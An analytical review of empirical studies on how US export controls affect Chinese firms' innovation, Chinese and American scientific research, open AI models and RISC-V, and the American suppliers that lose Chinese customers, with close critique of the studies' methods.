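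Most researchers estimate this counterfactual with a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change in affected firms − change in comparison firms

Suppose listed firms go from 20 patents a year to 26, while similar unlisted firms go from 20 to 24. Because the unlisted firms gained four patents without being listed, researchers would attribute only two of the listed firms' six extra patents to the listing. This is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the listing. Researchers can check whether the trends matched in earlier years, but they can't observe how many patents the listed firms would have produced had they not been listed.

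Comparing firms on the Entity List with unlisted firms can mislead because the US government doesn't pick firms at random. Hayakawa and Yang found that firms with higher output per worker and larger subsidies were more likely to be listed, and such firms might have pulled ahead of the rest anyway. Many researchers therefore use matching, which pairs each listed firm with an unlisted one that looked similar before the listing.

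Unlisted firms may react too, and matching can't correct for this. A company that fears being listed next may start developing its own parts. This shrinks the gap between listed and unlisted firms, so the estimate misses part of the national response.

### The 2007 rule on military uses

The best-designed study uses a rule that predates the chip controls by 15 years. In June 2007 BIS began to require licences for certain goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. The 2006 draft covered 77 product categories. After public comments, BIS reviewed how useful each product was to the military, how much of it American firms exported and whether other countries sold it. It dropped 18 categories and kept 59, mostly electrical equipment and machinery.

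*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a sample of about 10,000 Chinese manufacturers to compare firms that had imported at least one of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with firms that had imported only products dropped from the proposed controls. American officials had at first thought both sets of products worth controlling, so the two groups should be more alike than importers and firms in general. The study also compares firms within the same county and year, and allows for earlier differences in growth, research and patenting.

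The table shows how importers of controlled goods changed relative to the comparison group up to 2013. The middle columns give the share of firms with any imports, research spending or patents.

| Outcome | Share of firms before 2007 | Change in share (percentage points) | Change in amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled goods from the United States | 27% | −18.2 | −89.5% |
| Controlled goods from anywhere abroad | 53% | −10.1 | −55.4% |
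| Research spending | 32% | +3.6 | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | 12% | +2.8 | +41.3% |
| Patents related to controlled goods | 2% | +1.1 | +65.1% |
| Other patents | 12% | +2.9 | +41.6% |
| Active inventors | 14% | +2.3 | +30.4% |

Imports fell steeply even though the rule covered only military uses. American exporters, especially small ones, found it hard to judge a Chinese customer's ties to the armed forces, and many avoided any sale that might get them into trouble. Suppliers in other countries did not fill the gap.

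The increases in the last column are large partly because the firms started from a low base. Only 12% of them applied for a patent in a typical year before 2007, and the controls raised that share by about three percentage points. The exact percentages also depend on how researchers treat zeros, because most firms had no patents and many had no research spending.

Besides looking for substitutes, affected firms filed more patents unrelated to the controlled goods. They may have redesigned their products or moved into other lines of business. Private firms account for most of the response. The extra research had not made up for the lost inputs by 2013, when affected firms' sales were 3.4% lower and their capital 5.7% lower than the comparison group's trend implied.

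The results hold up fairly well. Patents granted by the Chinese authorities rose too, so the increase wasn't only in applications that failed. When Liu and colleagues matched firms individually, the gains in patents remained, but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant, meaning chance could explain it. A possible weakness is that China launched a 15-year technology plan in 2006. If the plan favoured the 59 controlled products over the 18 dropped ones, it caused some of the apparent effect of the controls.

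### The suppliers' response

Patents related to the controlled goods rose by 361% among Chinese companies that sold to the affected manufacturers and worked in the industries that make those goods. This fits the argument that controls create a market for domestic suppliers. Economists found a similar response outside China after Beijing cut its rare earth exports in 2010.

The share of these suppliers applying for a related patent rose by 4.4 percentage points, again from a very low base of about 2% in a typical year. Their total patenting did not rise significantly, so they may have redirected their research more than they expanded it.

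The study's method of identifying suppliers is also a problem. The tax records that show who sold to whom begin only in 2014, and Liu and colleagues applied that year's network to the whole period from 2000. A Chinese firm that learned to make a controlled product in 2010, and won customers because of it, would count as a supplier from 2000, which would make suppliers look more inventive than they were. The direction of the effect is believable, but I would not rely on its size.

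### What happens to research after a listing

A listing goes much further than the 2007 rule, because it applies to nearly everything that American export law covers and usually comes with a presumption of denial.

*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found that listing reduces innovation. The study identified 182 listed Chinese firms in a worldwide patent database and matched those listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sector that had similar patent histories. Listed firms' patent applications fell by 9.9% relative to their matches, and by 14.0% when each patent was weighted by how often later patents cited it.

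The entire decline in patenting came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Firms without such partners didn't patent less, and by some measures they patented more. After listing, firms had fewer American co-inventors per patent and slightly fewer European ones, but more from advanced Asian economies such as Japan and South Korea. The decline was smaller for firms with the largest stocks of earlier patents and for those in sectors where China was closer to the American technological frontier.

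Losing American co-inventors is a plausible cause of the fall in patenting, because they bring knowledge that a firm can't buy as a component. But firms with American co-inventors may also have sold more in the United States or relied more on American software, and their patenting could have fallen for those reasons instead.

Hayakawa and Yang examined research spending, which a company can change faster than its patent output. Among manufacturers and information technology firms on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges, they matched firms listed under export controls with similar firms that were not. Research spending did not change significantly in the year of listing or the year after. Total assets fell by about 6%, and government subsidies rose by about 23%. The study covered a short period and few listed firms, so it could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

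Other studies of stock-market companies report gains. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* (2025) finds that listed manufacturers filed about 28% more applications for invention patents. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) finds more patent applications, mostly from firms with strong competitors or high costs. *Export controls and innovation performance* (Anwar, Hu and colleagues, 2024) finds more innovation in both the listed firms and related industries. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* finds that research spending relative to firm size rose by 16.58% in the year after listing, but patents changed little or fell.

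| Study | Years covered | Matched firms? | Main change after listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 2006 to 2021 | yes | patents down 9.9% |
| Hayakawa and Yang | 2015 to 2022 | yes | no significant change in research spending |
| Anwar and colleagues | 1997 to 2021 | yes | more innovation |
| *Trading Quality for Quantity?* | 2015 to 2023 | no | patent applications up 28% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2017 to 2022 | no | more patent applications |
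| *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* | 2013 to 2022 | no | research intensity up 16.58% |

Poor comparison groups could explain some of the gains, but not all of them. Three of the four studies that report gains did not match firms, but the fourth, by Anwar and colleagues, did.

Some of the disagreement about research spending arises because some studies divide it by assets, sales or income, which can also change. If a firm's assets fall by 6% and its research budget stays the same, the ratio of research to assets rises by 6.4%. Hayakawa and Yang suspect that this accounts for the higher research intensity in earlier studies, but on their own figures it would explain less than half of a 16.58% rise. Ratios to sales or income, which Zhang and colleagues used, are even less reliable if listing reduces sales sharply.

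### Listed firms get smaller

Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, found that it does. They used a commercial database of company accounts covering both private and publicly traded firms. Of 1,227 Chinese organisations on the Entity List, 149 had enough data. Most of these were not very large, with an average of about 640 employees before they were added to the list.

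Over the five years after listing, firms' revenue was 58% lower than expected from the comparison firms, employment was 33% lower and total assets were 36% lower. Cash fell by 51%, and intangible assets, which include patents and software licences, fell by 61%. The revenue shortfall grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth, although the fifth-year figure comes only from firms that BIS listed before 2020.

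Albertson and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why restricting what a firm buys does so much harm to its sales. Worse components may make its products less attractive, customers may treat the listing as a warning, or the firm may be unable to fill its orders. Their data can't separate these explanations. Firms seem to have used up cash before closing factories or dismissing staff, which is consistent with managers hoping that the trouble would pass.

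The study found no significant effect on solvency, measured as the share of a firm's assets financed by its owners rather than its lenders. This is weak evidence that listed firms survive, because the sample included only firms with at least three years of accounts after their listing, which excluded any that went bankrupt within a year or two.

### Losing parts and losing colleagues

The 2007 rule and the Entity List affected innovation differently partly because they cut firms off from different inputs. The 2007 rule blocked importers from getting particular goods but left them free to work with American inventors and buy most other technology. These firms had a clear problem to solve and most of the means to solve it. A firm on the Entity List may lose its suppliers and its research partners at once.

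Cao and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since only firms with American partners patented less. They also found that patenting fell in fields that build on the sanctioned ones but rose modestly in fields whose inventions the sanctioned ones draw on, much as it did among suppliers after 2007. A direct test would compare firms that lost only goods with firms that lost only collaborators, but no study has done this yet.

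The studies also covered different kinds of firms. Most of those in the 2007 study had never applied for a patent, and a manufacturer that starts from nothing can improve a lot with ordinary engineering. Cao and colleagues included only firms that had filed patents in at least three years, whose further progress may depend more on ideas from abroad. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because in the 2007 study the firms with earlier patents increased their patenting most.

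The timing of the listings may also matter. BIS never added more than 25 Chinese firms in a year before 2018, but it has added about 140 a year since, including 308 in 2024. The listings that Cao and colleagues study end in 2019, while the studies of publicly traded companies mostly cover later ones. By then, Chinese firms and officials had seen what happened to Huawei and had more reason to prepare.

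### What patents do and don't measure

A patent application shows that someone has described an invention, which may or may not be useful. Chinese companies have had an extra reason to file because local governments long subsidized patents and still reward firms that follow industrial policy.

*Trading Quality for Quantity?* offers some evidence that listed firms file weaker applications. It measures the share of applications that the patent office grants within 18 months, which averages about 9% across all firms. Listing reduced this share by 3 to 4 percentage points. If a typical firm went from 100 applications to 128 while its quick-grant rate fell from 9% to 5.4%, it would get about seven quick grants instead of nine, and so have fewer good patents despite filing more applications.

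Quick grants are an imperfect measure of quality because the patent office gives priority to fields that the government favours. The decline was concentrated in state-owned companies and in fields outside industrial policy, so it may partly reflect those priorities. Citations, which Cao and colleagues used, are also imperfect because recent patents have had little time to be cited.

The general trend in Chinese patenting is another reason for caution. Boeing, Brandt and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation*, used a language model to judge the importance of patents from their abstracts, and found that average importance fell between 2000 and 2010 before recovering. That decline overlaps with the 2007 study. Because it affected both groups of importers, it doesn't invalidate the comparison, but a 41% increase in patents may not mean an equal increase in innovation.

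Patent counts can also miss progress. A patent makes an invention public, and a firm trying to replace restricted chip tools may prefer to keep its methods secret. Its patenting could then fall even as its engineers achieve more.

### Subsidies and sister companies

The rise in subsidies that Hayakawa and Yang found makes every estimate harder to interpret. If the government compensates a firm for being listed, difference-in-differences measures the combined effect of losing technology and receiving the compensation. That is a fair measure of what happens when the United States lists a firm, but it doesn't show that losing technology makes firms more inventive, since the subsidies might have produced the same research without any listing.

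Subsidies rose mainly for firms whose licence applications faced a presumption of denial. Firms under case-by-case review built up inventories instead, probably because they feared tighter rules. Either response could keep research going for a while. Hayakawa and Yang doubt that the government can afford to support every listed firm as the list grows. The list includes more than 1,300 Chinese-affiliated organisations, according to Caixin Global's *US Tightens Export Controls to Cover Subsidiaries of Blacklisted Firms* (2025).

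Studies of listed firms can also overstate losses when sales move within a company group. Suppose a listed firm and its unlisted sister each sell goods worth 100 million yuan, and half of the listed firm's orders move to the sister. The listed firm's revenue would fall by 50%, but the group's sales would not change. Albertson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe such shifts, so their 58% figure may overstate the damage to Chinese industry.

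There are signs that business moves from listed firms to unlisted affiliates. The Wire China's *China and the U.S. Entity List* (2020) reported that some listed research institutes of CETC, a state electronics group, had set up unlisted companies that could apparently still buy American goods. Albertson and colleagues also cite research by He and Lyu, who found that firms became more innovative after BIS listed another member of their business group. In November 2025, BIS suspended a rule that would have closed much of this gap by extending the restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed ones.

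Studies of stock-market companies have the opposite problem. Researchers usually count a company as being on the Entity List if its parent is, even though the restrictions did not automatically extend to subsidiaries in the years they studied. *Trading Quality for Quantity?*, for example, counts 14 companies controlled by the aircraft group AVIC. Many such companies could keep buying American goods, which would make the measured effect of the restrictions smaller. This may help explain why Hayakawa and Yang found a 6% fall in assets and Albertson and colleagues a 36% fall.

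### From the goods of 2007 to frontier chips

None of these studies isolates the effect of the October 2022 chip rules. Albertson and colleagues say their results don't cover controls on particular goods, which are the main restriction on AI chips and chipmaking tools. Applying the older findings to SMIC or Huawei therefore requires judging how similar the situations are.

The supplier result probably carries over best, but only to equipment such as etching and deposition machines. The response after 2007 came from domestic firms already in the relevant industries, and EUV lithography had no such firms.

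The chip controls are also much broader. A manufacturer that lost one component in 2007 could still buy foreign instruments, software and machine tools to develop a replacement. A Chinese chipmaker now faces restrictions on several of these at once. And the 2007 study follows firms for only six years, whereas ASML needed about two decades to bring EUV machines into mass production.

Cao and colleagues find that firms do worse in sectors far from the American frontier, which also suggests a weaker response in advanced chipmaking. But Beijing now spends far more on the chip industry than it spent on most of the goods covered by the 2007 rule, and Chinese engineers have more experience.

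The older evidence makes it likely that the chip controls have increased research by Chinese suppliers, but it can't show by how much, or how soon that research will produce competitive chips. A 41% increase in patents from firms that rarely patented is a poor indicator of whether a company can print a 5-nanometre circuit at an acceptable yield.

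## What do the controls do to scientific research?

University scientists have more protection from export controls than companies do, because American law exempts research they intend to publish. Studies of scientific decoupling find losses in both the United States and China, but they mostly measure the effects of criminal investigations, funding inquiries and political hostility that began before the chip controls. American research funders have recently started to use export control lists to decide whom scientists may work with.

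### What a laboratory may share

Under the "deemed export" rule, revealing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. The rule exempts permanent residents of the United States. A university in Texas may therefore need a licence before showing a Chinese doctoral student a toolmaker's confidential designs for a controlled etching machine.

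The fundamental research exemption exempts most university work from this rule. It covers research in science, engineering and mathematics whose results are ordinarily published, as long as the researchers haven't accepted limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. A sponsor may still check a draft for its own trade secrets. The policy dates from a 1985 presidential directive, under which the government would classify research it needed to protect and leave the rest open.

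The exemption covers only information that the research itself produces, not goods or confidential information that a laboratory receives from outside. Suppose the Chinese student designs an experimental processor. She can discuss the circuit with anyone and publish a paper about it. But the foundry's design kit, a set of confidential files that describe its manufacturing process, may contain controlled technology, so the university may need a licence before she can use it. Sending the finished prototype to a colleague in Beijing would be an ordinary export.

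BIS left deemed exports out of the licence requirement it introduced for advanced chips in October 2022. Older controls on chip technology still apply to foreign nationals, but the new rules changed much less for American laboratories than for Chinese ones.

### Instruments, software and chips in China

Beihang University and Northwestern Polytechnical University, which both do military research, have been on the Entity List since 2001, according to *多所中国高校被封杀，将禁止几乎所有科研合作！美国再出新规* (2026) by 丁香园, a Chinese medical website. Suppliers generally need a licence to send a listed university even ordinary American laboratory instruments. But the website found no separate entries for such leading universities as Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Zhejiang on the American lists it checked in July 2026.

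Listing an institution doesn't always cut off its supplies. BIS listed China's National University of Defense Technology in 2015 for supporting supercomputing and related nuclear activities. The Congressional Research Service reports that the American company Cadence sold the university chip design software between 2015 and 2021, pleaded guilty in July 2025 and faced penalties of about $213 million. The 2025 licence requirement for all Chinese buyers of design software lasted only about two months, probably too short to visibly affect research.

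The effect on academic computing power is harder to establish, because estimates of China's total supply don't separate universities from companies. Chinese academics face the same limits on buying accelerators as everyone else in the country, but they usually need far fewer chips, and a group that rents a few dozen abroad stays far below the threshold of the November 2026 rule. American academics also complain of too little computing power, because companies can outspend them, so a widening gap between Chinese universities and companies would be poor evidence of harm from the controls.

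### From export lists to research bans

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, announced a stricter policy on 8 July 2026. NSF's *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* would bar researchers from using its grants for research with organisations on certain government lists. Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* counts 12 lists, including the Entity List. Senior researchers with an NSF grant could not hold posts at a listed organisation or take research money from it. They and their university would have to certify that they complied, according to the University of Rochester. NSF planned to start the policy on 1 October 2026.

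*正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作* (胡, 2026), a commentary in China's official science newspaper, objects that American export rules exempt published basic research, so the Entity List gives no grounds for banning joint papers. This describes export law correctly, and the University of California, San Francisco likewise tells its staff that the lists rest on different laws and serve different purposes. But a funder can set conditions that go beyond export law, and NSF argued that existing policies did not adequately address the security risk.

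Two years earlier NSF had assessed projects case by case. Rebecca Keiser, its research security chief at the time, warned against being "fixated on achieving zero risk" (Mervis 2026, *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*). Whether the new policy would stop most collaborations depends on how many involve the leading universities that aren't listed. Caution may have the wider effect. The law firm Steptoe warns that universities could face claims under the False Claims Act, which penalises false statements made to obtain federal money. A professor who is unsure whether a co-author's institute belongs to a listed group may decide that the paper isn't worth the trouble.

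Other parts of the U.S. government have also moved to restrict international research collaboration. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, reportedly told grantees to ask permission before publishing with anyone at a foreign institution, and NASA told some of its own that papers with researchers in China might break its rules (Rock-Torcivia (2026), *Science agencies reportedly restricting international collaboration*). A bill introduced in Congress in May 2026 would ban federally funded collaboration with listed organisations, including joint supervision of students.

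NSF has since dropped some of its most controversial proposals on grants, but in December research groups were still asking it to narrow its rules on international collaboration, according to *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026).

### The dispute over NeurIPS

In March 2026 NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, published rules that appeared to exclude papers from Huawei and SMIC. China's largest federation of scientists and engineers announced a boycott, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. Senior researchers resigned their conference roles, and the China Computer Federation urged its members to disengage unless NeurIPS changed the rules, according to Caixin Global (2026).

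The rule was a mistake. According to The Transmitter, NeurIPS had linked to a Treasury Department search page that covers more restrictions than the conference has to follow. NeurIPS apologised and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. Its corrected rule, *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only "Specially Designated Nationals" and anyone affiliated with them. Americans may not provide services such as peer review to those on this list. Huawei and SMIC are on a different Treasury list, which bars Americans from investing in them but not from reviewing their papers.

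Neither Treasury list is an export control, and Huawei's researchers had kept publishing at American conferences after BIS listed the company in 2019. The engineering society IEEE also overreacted to that listing by barring Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

### Three studies of scientists

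Three studies use difference-in-differences to estimate how US–China tensions affected scientists. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) examines where scientists trained, whom they cited and how much they published as relations worsened from 2016. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examines American life scientists after the NIH began investigating undisclosed foreign funding in 2018. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) examines Chinese researchers after the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022 and often targeted academics.

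| Study | Group affected | Comparison group | Change in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flynn and colleagues | US-based, with Chinese names | US-based, with other names | output down 8 to 11% |
| Flynn and colleagues | China-based, mostly citing US over UK work | China-based, mostly citing UK over US work | no significant change in output |
| Jia and colleagues | US life scientists with past co-authors in China | US life scientists with co-authors in other countries | papers down 2.1%, citations down 10.1% |
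| Aghion and colleagues | Chinese, with US co-authors | Chinese, with European co-authors | citations down 6%, papers in top journals down about 9% |

Flynn and colleagues used 129,223 public CVs to see where doctoral students enrolled. After 2016, the share of ethnically Chinese students who chose an American university fell by 3.5 percentage points relative to other students, or 15% of the average rate. Among those from the best universities, the drop was 5.7 points. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. Flynn and colleagues estimate that the United States lost 5,760 Chinese doctoral students between 2016 and 2019, although a 15% cut to four yearly intakes of about 6,900 would be about 4,100 students.

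Chinese research teams also began to cite American work less. The American share of their references fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to the British share, and by 3.2 points for recent papers among the most cited 1% in their field. American teams cited Chinese work about as much as before.

Changes in citation habits may explain part of the decline in citations that Jia and colleagues found among American life scientists who had worked with China. They compared 35,140 of these scientists with 78,086 who had worked only with other countries. If the first group had more readers in China, and those readers began to cite American papers less, its citations would have fallen even if its research was as good as ever. The pandemic, which cut off travel to China, is another possible cause, but the decline began in 2019. Jia and colleagues also found a decline when they counted hit papers and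 allowed for journal rankings, so changes in citation habits are unlikely to explain all of it.

Flynn and colleagues found almost no loss among researchers in China who relied on American papers, while Aghion and colleagues found a clear loss among those who had worked with American colleagues. Losing a partnership should do more harm, because a scientist who can't work with a colleague can still read that colleague's papers. The World Bank's finding that listed firms patented less only if they had worked with American inventors fits this explanation.

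Aghion and colleagues calculate that Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 without the American restrictions, compared with the roughly 60,000 they did publish. The 72,000 figure is rough because it scales up an estimate for one group of researchers to the whole country, and because the comparison group may have benefited if Chinese scientists who lost American partners turned to European ones. The effect on the total number of Chinese papers was only about 4%.

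### Why these losses are mostly not due to export controls

None of these studies can measure the effects of the October 2022 chip rules. The first study's data end in 2019, the second's end in 2021, and the third treats all the research restrictions of 2018 as a single shock.

The pattern of the losses also suggests a cause other than export law. Flynn and colleagues found effects among people with Chinese surnames and non-Chinese given names, who are probably Chinese Americans, and the deemed export rule doesn't apply to American citizens. Applications and enrolments fell more in Republican-leaning states, although export rules are the same nationwide. Visa rules don't fully explain the losses either, because earlier research had found no rise in student visa refusals. Flynn and colleagues conclude that perceived hostility discouraged people who faced no formal barrier.

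Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists, who described lost funding, fewer Chinese students and a reluctance to begin new projects with China. Aghion and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which 16% of American scientists who had recently done research involving China had ended or suspended a collaboration early. Most of those who did said they wanted to distance themselves from Chinese partners because of the China Initiative.

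Export controls may still have added to the fear. A scientist who has read about prosecutions is more likely to avoid a listed university, even for work that the research exemption covers. A direct test would compare Chinese universities that BIS listed with similar unlisted ones, before and after the listing. Another would compare chip research with research in fields that need no controlled equipment.

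### The security case

Restricting collaboration can have an effect even though published papers are open to everyone, because collaborators also pass on skills that never appear in print, such as how to get an experiment to work or which approaches have already failed. In support of this argument, Aghion and colleagues found that the loss to Chinese researchers was about four times what it would have been if each American had contributed only an equal share of the joint papers. Restricting collaboration would have achieved little if Americans had been easy to replace.

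The controls are easiest to justify for institutions that work directly for the armed forces. Helping the National University of Defense Technology build better supercomputers could benefit Chinese weapons designers, whether or not anyone publishes the results. Funding can also create obligations. CBS News' *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign entities* describes records showing that American universities have accepted millions of dollars from organisations on government watch lists.

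The case for keeping students out is weaker. Flynn and colleagues report that 83% of the Chinese students who finished science and engineering doctorates in the United States in 2012 stayed in the country. Some of those who leave may take sensitive knowledge with them, but if the United States turned all Chinese students away, it would mostly lose people who would have worked in its own laboratories.

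The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, argues for targeted protection of the kind the United States used in the early Cold War, with open scientific exchange elsewhere. Such exchange also lets American scientists see what their rivals are doing. Supporters of a general ban can answer that Chinese institutions make it hard to tell military research from civilian research, so case-by-case checks will miss some military work.

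Broad pressure may not even fall on the right subjects. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, found that between 2018 and 2022 the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell by 2.7 percentage points in engineering but by 17.3 points in psychology. She attributes the difference to scientists keeping the partnerships they valued most and letting weaker ones go. She doesn't claim to have measured the effect of policy, and her figures combine all foreign partners, so they wouldn't show a switch from American to European ones.

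### Where Chinese research stands

Wagner's totals imply that Chinese scientists published about 140,000 papers with foreign partners in 2018 and 230,000 in 2025, a rise of 64%. These papers still fell from 23% to 18% of all Chinese papers, because the number of purely Chinese papers grew faster. The purely Chinese papers were cited about 15% less than the world average in 2018 and roughly as often as the average in 2025.

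Chinese and American researchers are working together less. Their joint research on critical technologies peaked in 2019, although the United States is still China's largest partner, according to ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*. 胡 cites a Quincy Institute finding that joint papers in all fields fell by 20% between 2017 and 2024.

China was publishing more chip research than the United States before the controls could have had much effect. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory counted about 475,000 papers on chip design and manufacturing from 2018 to 2023. Around 34% had an author at a Chinese institution and 15% at an American one. Among the most-cited tenth of papers, the shares were about 50% and 22%. In 2023 Chinese institutions also overtook American ones in papers accepted at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference, the field's leading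 meeting, and stayed ahead for the next two years.

Conference papers are a poor guide to how advanced a country's chip factories are. A university can publish an excellent design for a radio or power circuit made on a 28-nanometre process, which the controls largely don't restrict, while American and Taiwanese companies keep much of their work on the newest processes secret. China's lead in papers shows that it has plenty of trained chip designers, but they need a foundry that can make their most advanced designs.

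### Did the controls cause China's turn to open models?

Chinese companies now release most of the leading open-weight models. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) argue in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that American restrictions made openness more attractive, because open models reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. Openness also helps developers with few chips, who can't serve users around the world but can let them run the model on their own hardware.

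The study's main test uses GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Jin and colleagues counted forks, or copies that users make of a project, for five weeks before and after four American policy events. Around these events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project in the group the researchers associate with China and by 0.012 in the American group. The gap was widest around the export controls.

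However, the study separates the two countries only by time of day, assigning forks made before 18:00 to China and later ones to the United States. GitHub records times in Coordinated Universal Time, so the "Chinese" hours also include the working day in India and Europe and the morning in New York. If forks had risen evenly around the clock, the 18-hour group would have gained three times as much as the six-hour group. It actually gained about twelve times as much, so the unequal split can't explain the whole difference, but much of the increase attributed to China may have come from other countries.

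Other events also make the effect of the controls hard to isolate. DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after that month's new chip rules, and a popular open model would attract forks even without the rules. One of the four events, the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, mainly subsidised American chipmaking.

Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese researchers published more papers on saving computing power after October 2022, relative to American researchers. They compared the number of these papers, not their share of all AI papers. Chinese AI research was growing quickly overall, so the gap would probably have widened even if researchers' interests had stayed the same.

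The study claims only an association, and the history suggests that the controls were at most one cause. China's government was already promoting open collaboration in 2015 and included open source in its 2021 five-year plan. Meta released open models in the United States, where export controls did not limit its supply of chips. Baidu faced the same restrictions as other Chinese companies but kept its main models closed until June 2025, months after DeepSeek's open models became popular. Competition for users therefore seems to explain the timing at least as well as the controls do. The controls probably strengthened the trend, because having other people run and improve a model is more useful when chips are scarce.

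American scientists benefit from China's open models. Jin and colleagues found that American scientists mention these models in papers about as often as Chinese scientists do. The models hardly appear in American patents, which the researchers attribute partly to companies' legal caution. Publication delay is probably another reason, because the patent office usually publishes applications 18 months after filing.

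### Open chip designs

RISC-V is an open instruction set, the list of basic commands that a processor understands. Most processors use instruction sets owned by Arm or by Intel and AMD, so designers need those companies' permission. Anyone may use RISC-V, and American export law doesn't restrict it because it is a published standard. The organisation that maintains it moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 to reassure members who worried about trade restrictions.

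Chinese interest in RISC-V began before the 2022 controls, so they can't have caused it. Alibaba announced a RISC-V processor in July 2019, two months after BIS listed Huawei, and such a design takes much longer than that to develop. The Chinese Academy of Sciences started an open processor project, XiangShan, in 2020. The threat of losing access to Arm's designs is a more plausible reason for the investment that followed.

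RISC-V is an open instruction set, so a Chinese team can use it without a foreign licence, but the team still needs design software and a foundry. To make a fast RISC-V processor in China, it depends on SMIC's limited supply of advanced wafers.

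## What do the controls cost chip firms in the countries that impose them?

When BIS blacklists a Chinese company, its American suppliers tend to lose revenue, profit and staff, and they don't find enough new buyers over the next three years to make up for the loss. American chip companies as a whole still had record sales and record research spending in 2025, mostly because of demand for AI chips outside China. Industry-backed forecasts had predicted much greater harm, with falling sales reducing American research until foreign rivals took the lead, but that has not happened. The companies might have sold even more without the controls, but it is hard to establish how much more.

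### Suppliers of blacklisted customers

The best measurements come from *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a New York Fed study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024, revised February 2025). They identified all the Chinese organisations, 732 in total, that had been added to the Entity List or to two related BIS lists, one for military users and one for firms whose use of American goods BIS couldn't verify. They then used a commercial database of business relationships, compiled from company filings, press releases and news reports, to identify 176 American suppliers that were doing business with one of these organisations at about the time BIS listed it.

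The study uses difference-in-differences to compare each affected supplier with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China, but not to listed customers, from three years before the listing to three years after.

| Outcome for affected suppliers | Change relative to similar exporters |
|---|---|
| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Operating profit | down by 25% of its average |
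| Cash flow | down by 20% of its average |
| Employees | −6.6% |
| Investment in buildings and equipment | no significant change |

Banks also became more cautious about lending to affected suppliers. Using confidential loan records, Crosignani and colleagues found that these suppliers got smaller term loans, with higher interest margins and shorter maturities, while their credit lines did not change.

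A revenue loss of 8.6% is large given that Chinese companies made up only 9.4% of these suppliers' customers on average. Either the Chinese customers they lost were unusually big buyers or the suppliers lost business elsewhere too. The suppliers pulled back further than the law required. They ended relationships with unlisted Chinese customers 50 to 75% more often than the comparison firms did, and they took on 60 to 68% fewer new Chinese customers. They may have feared that an unlisted buyer would pass goods on to a listed one, or that BIS would list the buyer next.

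The suppliers did not replace these customers. They had about as many American customers as before, and the share of their customers in Europe and friendly Asian countries did not rise. American customers became a larger share of the total only because the total shrank.

The study's comparison of company accounts may exaggerate the losses because it leaves out 17 of 156 suppliers. The economists excluded them because the first listing of their customer was not the one that had hurt their share price most, and this removed some firms that barely suffered. The results were similar, though less precise, with all 17 included.

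The study covers all industries, so its results include makers of industrial machinery and telecoms parts as well as chipmakers. Its data on share prices and company accounts end in 2022, and its data on customers and bank loans end in September 2023, so it mostly predates the AI boom. A newer survey gives a similar impression. *US firms pay price for Trump’s China tariffs, export controls, study finds* (Seth, 2026) reports that American members of the US-China Business Council complained of lost sales, and that there were few signs of production returning to the United States. This is weaker evidence, because the council represents companies that do business in China and its survey covers tariffs as well as export controls.

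### What the $130 billion measures

The study's best-known figure is a $130 billion fall in the market value of affected suppliers. It comes from an event study, which measures how share prices react to a piece of news. For each day, the economists calculated

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

The expected return depends on how the share usually moves with the market and with certain groups of shares, such as those of small companies. Suppose a share normally moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. If the market rises 1% and the share falls 1%, its abnormal return is −2.2%. The total reaction is the sum of the daily abnormal returns.

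Over the 20 days after a customer's listing, suppliers' shares lost an average of 2.5% in this way, or $857 million for the average supplier. Multiplying the average loss by the 156 suppliers with share price data gives $134 billion, which the study rounds to $130 billion. The study's first version reported the same 2.5% and $130 billion, according to Liberty Street Economics' *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024).

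The method isolates the effect of the news well. Most of the fall came within a few days of the announcement, with no significant fall in the ten days before it. The listings were spread over 13 years, so an unrelated event on one day is unlikely to explain the average.

The dollar total is less certain than the percentage. The average loss of $857 million is 2.5% of about $34 billion, which seems to be the average value of the suppliers. If large companies lost a smaller percentage than small ones, the true total is lower. The total could also be too low, because the study counts one loss per supplier even though some had several customers listed at different times. Counting all 250 events at the average loss would give $214 billion.

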